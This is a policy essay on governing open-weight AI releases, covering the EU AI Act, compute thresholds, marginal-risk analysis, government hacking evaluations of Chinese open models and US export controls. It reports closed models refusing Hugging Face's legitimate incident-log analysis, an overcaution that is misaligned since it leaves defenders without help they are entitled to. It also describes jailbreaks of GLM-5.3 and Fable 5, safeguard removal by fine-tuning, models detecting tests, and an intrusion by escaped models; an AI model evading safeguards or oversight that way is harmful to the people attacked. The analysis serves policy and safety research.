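The standard Remler proposes in Just Security would cover models from every country, but it could still single out China. Among other things, it would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", a test that an American model is unlikely to fail. Remler expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing the whole standard, and he would use the results to justify restrictions on hosting Chinese models.

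Some buyers have good reason to care about political bias, but China would not agree to a test that treats it as the adversary. Governments are more likely to agree on a common rule if it covers only dangers they all recognise. Neutrality also requires testing more than one country's models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, had published assessments only of American systems until it examined the Chinese model Kimi K3.

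### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a law that applies regardless of a model's country of origin. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its rules are lighter for open models, within limits.

Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. A developer qualifies if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. It then need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which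 includes large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

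Kimi K3 might not qualify for the exemption even without systemic risk, because its licence sets commercial conditions for large hosts.

#### Counting operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took at least 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

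A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per training token. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, the base of one of Singapore's models, on 36 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, fewer than half as many as Alibaba used, and it very probably did. The number of training tokens matters as much as the number of parameters, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed parameter count, such as the roughly 70 billion that Huxiu gives.

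#### How developers have responded

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

American developers of open models are divided over the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon signed it, but Nvidia and Meta are not among the signatories. Meta rejected the code as too restrictive, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. France's Mistral signed, but no Chinese developer did.

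Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed by August 2026. Huxiu suggests that signing and promoting their models in Europe could lead Beijing to tighten its limits on weights leaving China, while holding back would bring closer scrutiny in Europe and less influence over its rules. A simpler possible reason is that developers who give their weights away may earn too little in Europe to justify the paperwork.

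A missing signature does not prove secrecy, however. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Meta and Google used many safety-related terms, while Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Only 21.2 per cent of the 500 models came with an acceptable-use policy. Disclosure was almost unrelated to a model's popularity, so customers do not seem to be forcing companies to say more. Counting safety terms cannot show whether anyone tested a model well, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure depends heavily on the developer's habits.

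#### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm.

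Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, which could give it some warning before the weights are released. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with developers as the preferred first step in enforcement, with formal powers available if needed.

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading laboratories how they prevent theft of their models and how much access they give outside testers. The Commission also asked more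 than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer was among them.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to go beyond questions and enforce the law with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The law's text does not distinguish by country of origin, but the publicly known safety enquiries have gone to two American companies known mainly for closed models. The test will be whether the Commission evaluates a model like K3.1 Pro, and what it does if the model fails.

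### Between publishing and withholding

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access instead of a choice between full release and none, with openness depending on evidence that a release is safe enough. Developers could still publish most models in full. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download its weights. The UK Biobank similarly shares health data with approved researchers who meet its security standards.

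Restricting downloads to verified users stops working once a single copy leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week the weights appeared on public websites. Verified downloads suit a model whose leak would be tolerable, but not one that could help cause a pandemic.

As a middle ground, the three researchers suggest sandboxes, controlled computing environments where a wider group of outsiders can run lower-risk experiments without holding the weights. A sandbox prevents simple copying and lets its operator watch for abuse, but it gives up much of what Singapore or Rio wants from an open model, since the operator can shut it down and a hospital may have to send its data there. Someone also has to pay for the computing and the checks on users.

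Developers can also stage a release over time. Moonshot waited eleven days before publishing K3's weights, though perhaps not as a safety measure. Outside testers could use such an interval, and a common rule could set its minimum length. But testers who can use a model only through the developer's service usually cannot fine-tune it freely, so they may miss what it can do without safeguards. To test for this, they would need private access to the weights before publication.

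Better safeguards could allow fuller release of more capable models. Özcan and colleagues point to methods that make safeguards hard to remove, and to "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Both are at an early stage. The researchers also acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

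All these arrangements need someone to decide which level a model belongs to. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general ability. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so this doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, and nobody had published results from the same weapons tests on both models. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to agree on such tests and thresholds first, because formal international standards take too long.

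### Whether thresholds favour large companies

Extensive testing costs about the same whether a company sells access to its model or gives it away. OpenAI can spread the expense over millions of paying customers, while an open developer may earn nothing from most of its users. Large companies also have the staff to help write the rules. Hassabis's proposed body would come from the industry, and Loke and Casper's working group would take advice from leading developers. If those developers propose expensive procedures they already follow, newcomers will suffer most.

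The usual way to avoid burdening small developers is to exempt small models. The European Commission says its safety chapter concerns only a small number of developers, and a university that adapts a modest model is unlikely to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which are not small, would bear a real burden, but governments could reduce it by paying for the tests. Remler's estimate of the cost of American testing, 60 million dollars a year, is a tiny fraction of what the leading laboratories spend.

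Compute thresholds have a more serious fault, because they measure how much computing went into a model rather than how dangerous it is. Amodei points out that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch. A distilled model could therefore have dangerous abilities while staying below the EU's threshold, and an inefficient developer could exceed it with a harmless model. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, so a model can count as frontier AI in the EU but not in California. Regulators also depend on developers to declare how much computing they used, and November's open letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

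The number of operations used to train a model is still useful as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Cheap, standard tests of dangerous abilities could then catch smaller models that the filter misses, and the limits on release should depend on the results of those tests.

### Whether a common rule would be too weak or too late

An agreement among many governments may contain little that any of them would find inconvenient. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration that endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the particular risks of advanced open models. Even so, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

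A weak common rule does more harm for open weights than in many other areas of regulation, where stricter countries can make up for it by adding their own requirements. If the common rule lets a Chinese or American company publish a dangerous model, a stricter law in France cannot remove the file from a criminal's computer in another country. The countries whose developers are at the frontier therefore need to accept the strict part of the rule. Other countries can help draft it, but the United States and China both have to sign.

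Regulation is also slow. The EU published its code in July 2025 and sent its first formal requests 13 months later, while open models now follow closed ones by only a few months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

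Governments can test models faster than they can pass laws. British and American government testers produced a joint assessment of K3 within days, though it gave them no power to stop the model's release. Governments could begin by agreeing to run the same tests on every frontier model and publish the results, then use that evidence to negotiate limits. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network. Remler proposes adding regular joint assessments among close partners, but a group of only American allies would have no authority over the companies that publish the strongest open models.

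## How much danger open release adds, and how much it helps defenders

Limits on release make sense only for models whose publication would make the world noticeably more dangerous. This marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do, is harder to establish than whether a model is dangerous in itself. If a model can explain how to break into a company's network, but older models and free tools already help with this equally well, publishing its weights adds little risk.

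### The marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. One of its worked examples is using AI to find software flaws automatically.

An analyst starts by describing the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency pose different threats even if they use the same model. The analyst then estimates how much of the risk exists without open models. Attackers were using automated tools to search for flaws for years before those models, and some of the tools were free. Third, the analyst lists existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own systems, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and layers of security limit the damage any one flaw can cause.

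The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models increase the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. The fifth step is to judge how easily defenders could adapt, for example by using AI to test their own code. In the last step the analyst states the assumptions behind the result. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

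The same method produced a very different result for sexual images of real people made without their consent, where Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. There were already victims, and no good defence was in sight.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools and models people already have, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

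#### What to compare a release with

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from the choice of comparison. Kimi K3 gives an amateur hacker far more help than a web search does, but it adds less if the hacker has already downloaded another strong open model. Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a very large total change, because each step can look small. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

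Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail. A fair estimate of the danger open release adds should compare it with what a malicious user can actually get from a closed service, given its refusals and account bans.

Even a good estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding the model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

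### Tests of hacking ability

The evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since 2024. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

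The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot keep to a long plan rather than because the next step is technically too hard.

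AISI estimated from these results a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research reached a similar estimate of 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, used Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found a lag of six to seven months. Open models therefore seem to trail by slightly longer in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months.

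#### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

In late July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a known flaw and has to develop an exploit, a working way to attack through it. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

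K3 also reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access.

Open models soon improved on this. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It published the weights two weeks later. According to Z.ai's own model card, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. It was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but worse than both at exploiting them.

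Moonshot then published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on the institute's newer ranges, which have stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and restricts access to it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. There were too few successes to rank the two models, but they are clearly close. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about 42 dollars.

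These ranges have no human defenders who might notice the attack and respond, so AISI cautions that success on them does not show a model could break into a well-defended network. K3.1 Pro also failed on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Two closed models had already solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

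Open models are still about five months behind the best closed models, but the capabilities they gain after that delay are much more dangerous than they were a year ago. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

#### Ability with and without safeguards

In the July assessment, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get the same models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's requests.

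Z.ai's two-week delay does not seem to have made GLM-5.3 much safer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, but the government tests of the Kimi models also found little resistance.

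An open-weight model that trails the frontier can still be the best one available to a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards. Its release adds more to what that criminal can do than the lag suggests. It adds much less to what a state agency with skilled hackers and its own tools can do.

Price also matters because an attacker who fails can try again. According to AISI, a full run of The Last Ones cost about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three. Defenders who test their own networks benefit from the same low prices.

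### A biological threat

Governments also worry that a model could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. Much of the relevant information is already in journals and online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. Information may not be the main obstacle, because the work also takes practical skill, equipment and materials, some of which are controlled.

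Since then models have become better at the practical side. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Diagnosing failed experiments is probably the most worrying of these abilities, because it could partly replace years of experience.

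However, good answers do not necessarily make a novice competent in the laboratory. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use the AI models of the time while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but there was no clear benefit overall. So few people completed the set that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved a lot since.

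The marginal risk is therefore much less certain in biology than in hacking. AISI's lag estimate does not resolve this, because the institute warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

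Developers of open models have fewer ways to take that precaution because, as the report notes, users can more easily remove the safeguards. The developer of a closed model who is unsure about it can release it, watch how people use it and tighten the rules later, while the developer of an open model has to decide before publication how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Safeguards that last

Anyone with a model's weights can remove most of the safeguards its developer added. Some researchers therefore try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all, so that there is less to recover.

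The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Stephen Casper also proposed the US-China working group on open models. The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text, using a keyword search to find suspect documents and then a small AI model to check them. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

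The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Those trained on filtered text knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

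Filtering has limits, some of which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues demonstrated. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a web search. Their models were also far smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out some of what its training text left out. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that further training restored some abilities that the developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model, had tried to exclude by filtering. Filtering makes misuse harder, which may stop an amateur but probably not a well-equipped laboratory.

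Filtering training text is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. The most dangerous biological knowledge is a small part of that text, and few users need it. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing or repairing software, which is what most customers want a coding model to do.

K3.1 Pro shows how hard it is to separate the danger of open release from its benefit to defenders. Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), partly by cutting hacking material from the data (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Six weeks later AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5. The model might have been stronger without the cuts, but it still reached a level that Anthropic considers too dangerous for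 general access.

#### Testing for the worst case

A developer that cannot rely on safeguards can still test what people could do with its model without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI trained one version of the model to answer difficult biology questions using a web browser, and another on security contests, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose.

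Both versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level of danger the company calls "High". The biological version was only slightly better than existing open models. This was a test of marginal risk, because OpenAI compared the altered model with what people could already use.

The results are now out of date, especially for hacking. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a closed model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in hacking ability for the first time, as a precaution. By July AISI had found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as that model on short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. So within a year of the gpt-oss release, people could download a model with roughly the hacking ability at which OpenAI adds safeguards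 to its own models.

The method is still useful, and any common rule on release would probably need something like it. But a developer can test only for the forms of misuse it thinks of, and customers keep altering a model after the test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that frontier models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes pre-release results less reliable. It recommends deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new evaluation.

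### How open models help defenders

By the time Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 break-in, the intruder had spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company did not yet know that the escaped OpenAI models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

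The investigators first sent the log through commercial services to Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). The attempt failed because the log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data, including passwords and keys, stayed within the company.

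Other defenders have had similar trouble. SC Media, a security news site, quotes Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024, noting that looking for software flaws with a closed model is not necessarily misuse. Their assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools did not hold for Hugging Face that weekend.

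Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on closed models. Closed developers could instead give verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos, and the organisations it selected found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Because open models trail closed ones by several months, a programme like this gives defenders a head start.

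But verified access helps only the organisations that the developer selects, and they may have to send the developer sensitive data. A small software company or a hospital in a poor country is unlikely to be among the first selected. Open models are available to both, though running a strong one is hard. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Hugging Face had engineers and hardware that most victims of an attack lack, so its success is better evidence of what a well-prepared defender can do than of what others could do.

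#### Why patches spread faster than vaccines

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute over whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

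Delangue is right that defences can spread quickly. A company that repairs a flaw in its browser can send the repair to a billion devices within days. But somebody has to install each repair, and a hospital may be unable to restart its equipment or may use software that nobody maintains. Open models make it cheaper to find and repair flaws, but they do much less to speed up installation. Defenders are likely to have the advantage in large, well-maintained systems, and attackers in neglected ones.

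Defence is much slower in biology. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, as most vaccines take years, but many poorer countries still waited months longer for doses. AI may help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to much of the world's population.

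A five-month lag between closed and open models can be valuable in computer security, because software companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair many flaws before an open model can exploit them. In biology, five months would be too short to develop most vaccines, let alone distribute them. That justifies more caution about publishing a model that might help someone make a pathogen, even though the evidence of marginal risk is weaker for biology than for hacking.

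### What incidents show so far

Incident reports provide little evidence of what people have done with open language models, as opposed to what tests show the models can do. The best-documented harm from open weights still comes from image models, which people have used to make sexual images of real women and of children.

Keeping weights private does not prevent serious misuse or accidents. Some of the best-documented break-ins by AI involved closed models. The Hugging Face intruder ran on OpenAI's models, including one that had not been released. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases.

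These incidents cannot show that open models are safer, because misuse of closed models is easier to see. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the requests passed through its computers. If the group had run an open model on private servers, the model's developer would have had no record of the requests, and the victims might never have learned which model was involved. When Hugging Face published its first account of the intrusion, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a closed or an open model.

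The record is also too short to say much about the latest models. K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for about five weeks when AISI published its results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI in their operations, but that it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Governments can reasonably learn from incidents in computer security, where attacks are frequent and most are limited in scale. They could learn more if investigators routinely reported which model an attacker used, when they can identify it, and whether an older model would have been good enough. Governments cannot rely on learning from incidents for biological weapons, because the first clear incident could be a pandemic.

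## What one country can control on its own

A government can stop a developer within its jurisdiction from publishing a model it considers too dangerous to share. After publication, it can act only on the companies and machines that people use to find and run the weights. In 2026 the United States and China both turned to export controls, which require a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons.

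### Why published weights escape American export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main American export controls, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover technical information as well as physical goods. Emailing a controlled chip design to Shenzhen is an export, and giving it to a Chinese colleague in California may be a "deemed export" to China.

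The regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that is already "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, something counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from an open library. The definition does not depend on how dangerous the item is. An American therefore normally needs no export licence to send a copy of a freely downloadable model to a laboratory in Shanghai.

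The Commerce Department wrote this exclusion and can make exceptions to it. It has already made one for files for 3D-printing guns, which remain under export controls even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

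An exception would also defeat much of the purpose of open release. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. A Chinese company that uploads its own model from Beijing could ignore the American rule.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control public software before. Until the end of 1996, it classed strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export.

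The Commerce Department then took over the controls and closed part of this gap. Its Bureau of Industry and Security still publishes rules under which putting encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach may count as an export. Hecker (1999), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations*, warned open-source developers that they could break the law without sending anything out of the country.

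The controls did lead American companies to sell weakened versions of their software abroad, often with keys so short that an attacker could try every one. Some websites still supported these weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed how to exploit them. Foreign buyers also had reason to look elsewhere. William Reinsch, who once ran the export-control system as an under secretary of commerce, lists encryption among the technologies for which they did so, in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*.

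In 2000 the US government began to let developers publish encryption source code if they notified it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed many public encryption programs from the export regulations. The bureau reasoned that controlling them achieved nothing because anyone could already download them.

Other countries never had to follow the stricter American approach. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries now coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software that people may pass on without restriction. This allowed a German programmer to release GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP, in 1999. The same exemption would cover published weights today. Every member, including Russia, would have to agree to change it, and China is not a member.

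The encryption precedent is a strong argument against trying to control weights after publication, but weaker evidence about what governments can do beforehand. One capable programmer can write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so a government has far fewer developers to watch.

### The Diffusion rule and its exclusion for open models

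In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the American export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

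The rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. It exempted companies from 18 allied countries and territories if they met security conditions, but most other applicants could expect a refusal. It also covered weights made abroad with advanced chips under American control. It placed no new limits on foreigners who used a model through an app or API, because the bureau wanted to keep the files secure while letting people benefit from the models.

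Published weights were exempt at any size. The bureau knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations. It judged that the benefits of open release, including to small research groups and companies, outweighed the risks "for now", and promised to keep watching the risks.

The rule might not have covered Kimi K3 even if it had been a closed model. To reach 10^26 operations, K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. This rough estimate uses the same method that very probably puts K3 over the EU's threshold.

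The exemption also covered modified models. Someone could download a published model and train it further with up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or more in some cases, without the controls applying to the result. That allowance alone is twice the computing threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk.

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. A stronger open model from a Chinese company would therefore have automatically exempted some American closed models. Even the most ambitious American control on weights rested on the assumption that Washington could protect only a lead over models that were already public.

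The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. More than a year later, Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, that the administration was still not enforcing the controls on models.

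### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

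The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem. Anthropic called it routine defensive work and reported that every other model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

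On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

#### Whether a prompt is an export

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. A person who prompts Fable receives only an answer, not its weights or code, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

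Commerce could reply that foreigners with access to a model can distill it. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing. Someone can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

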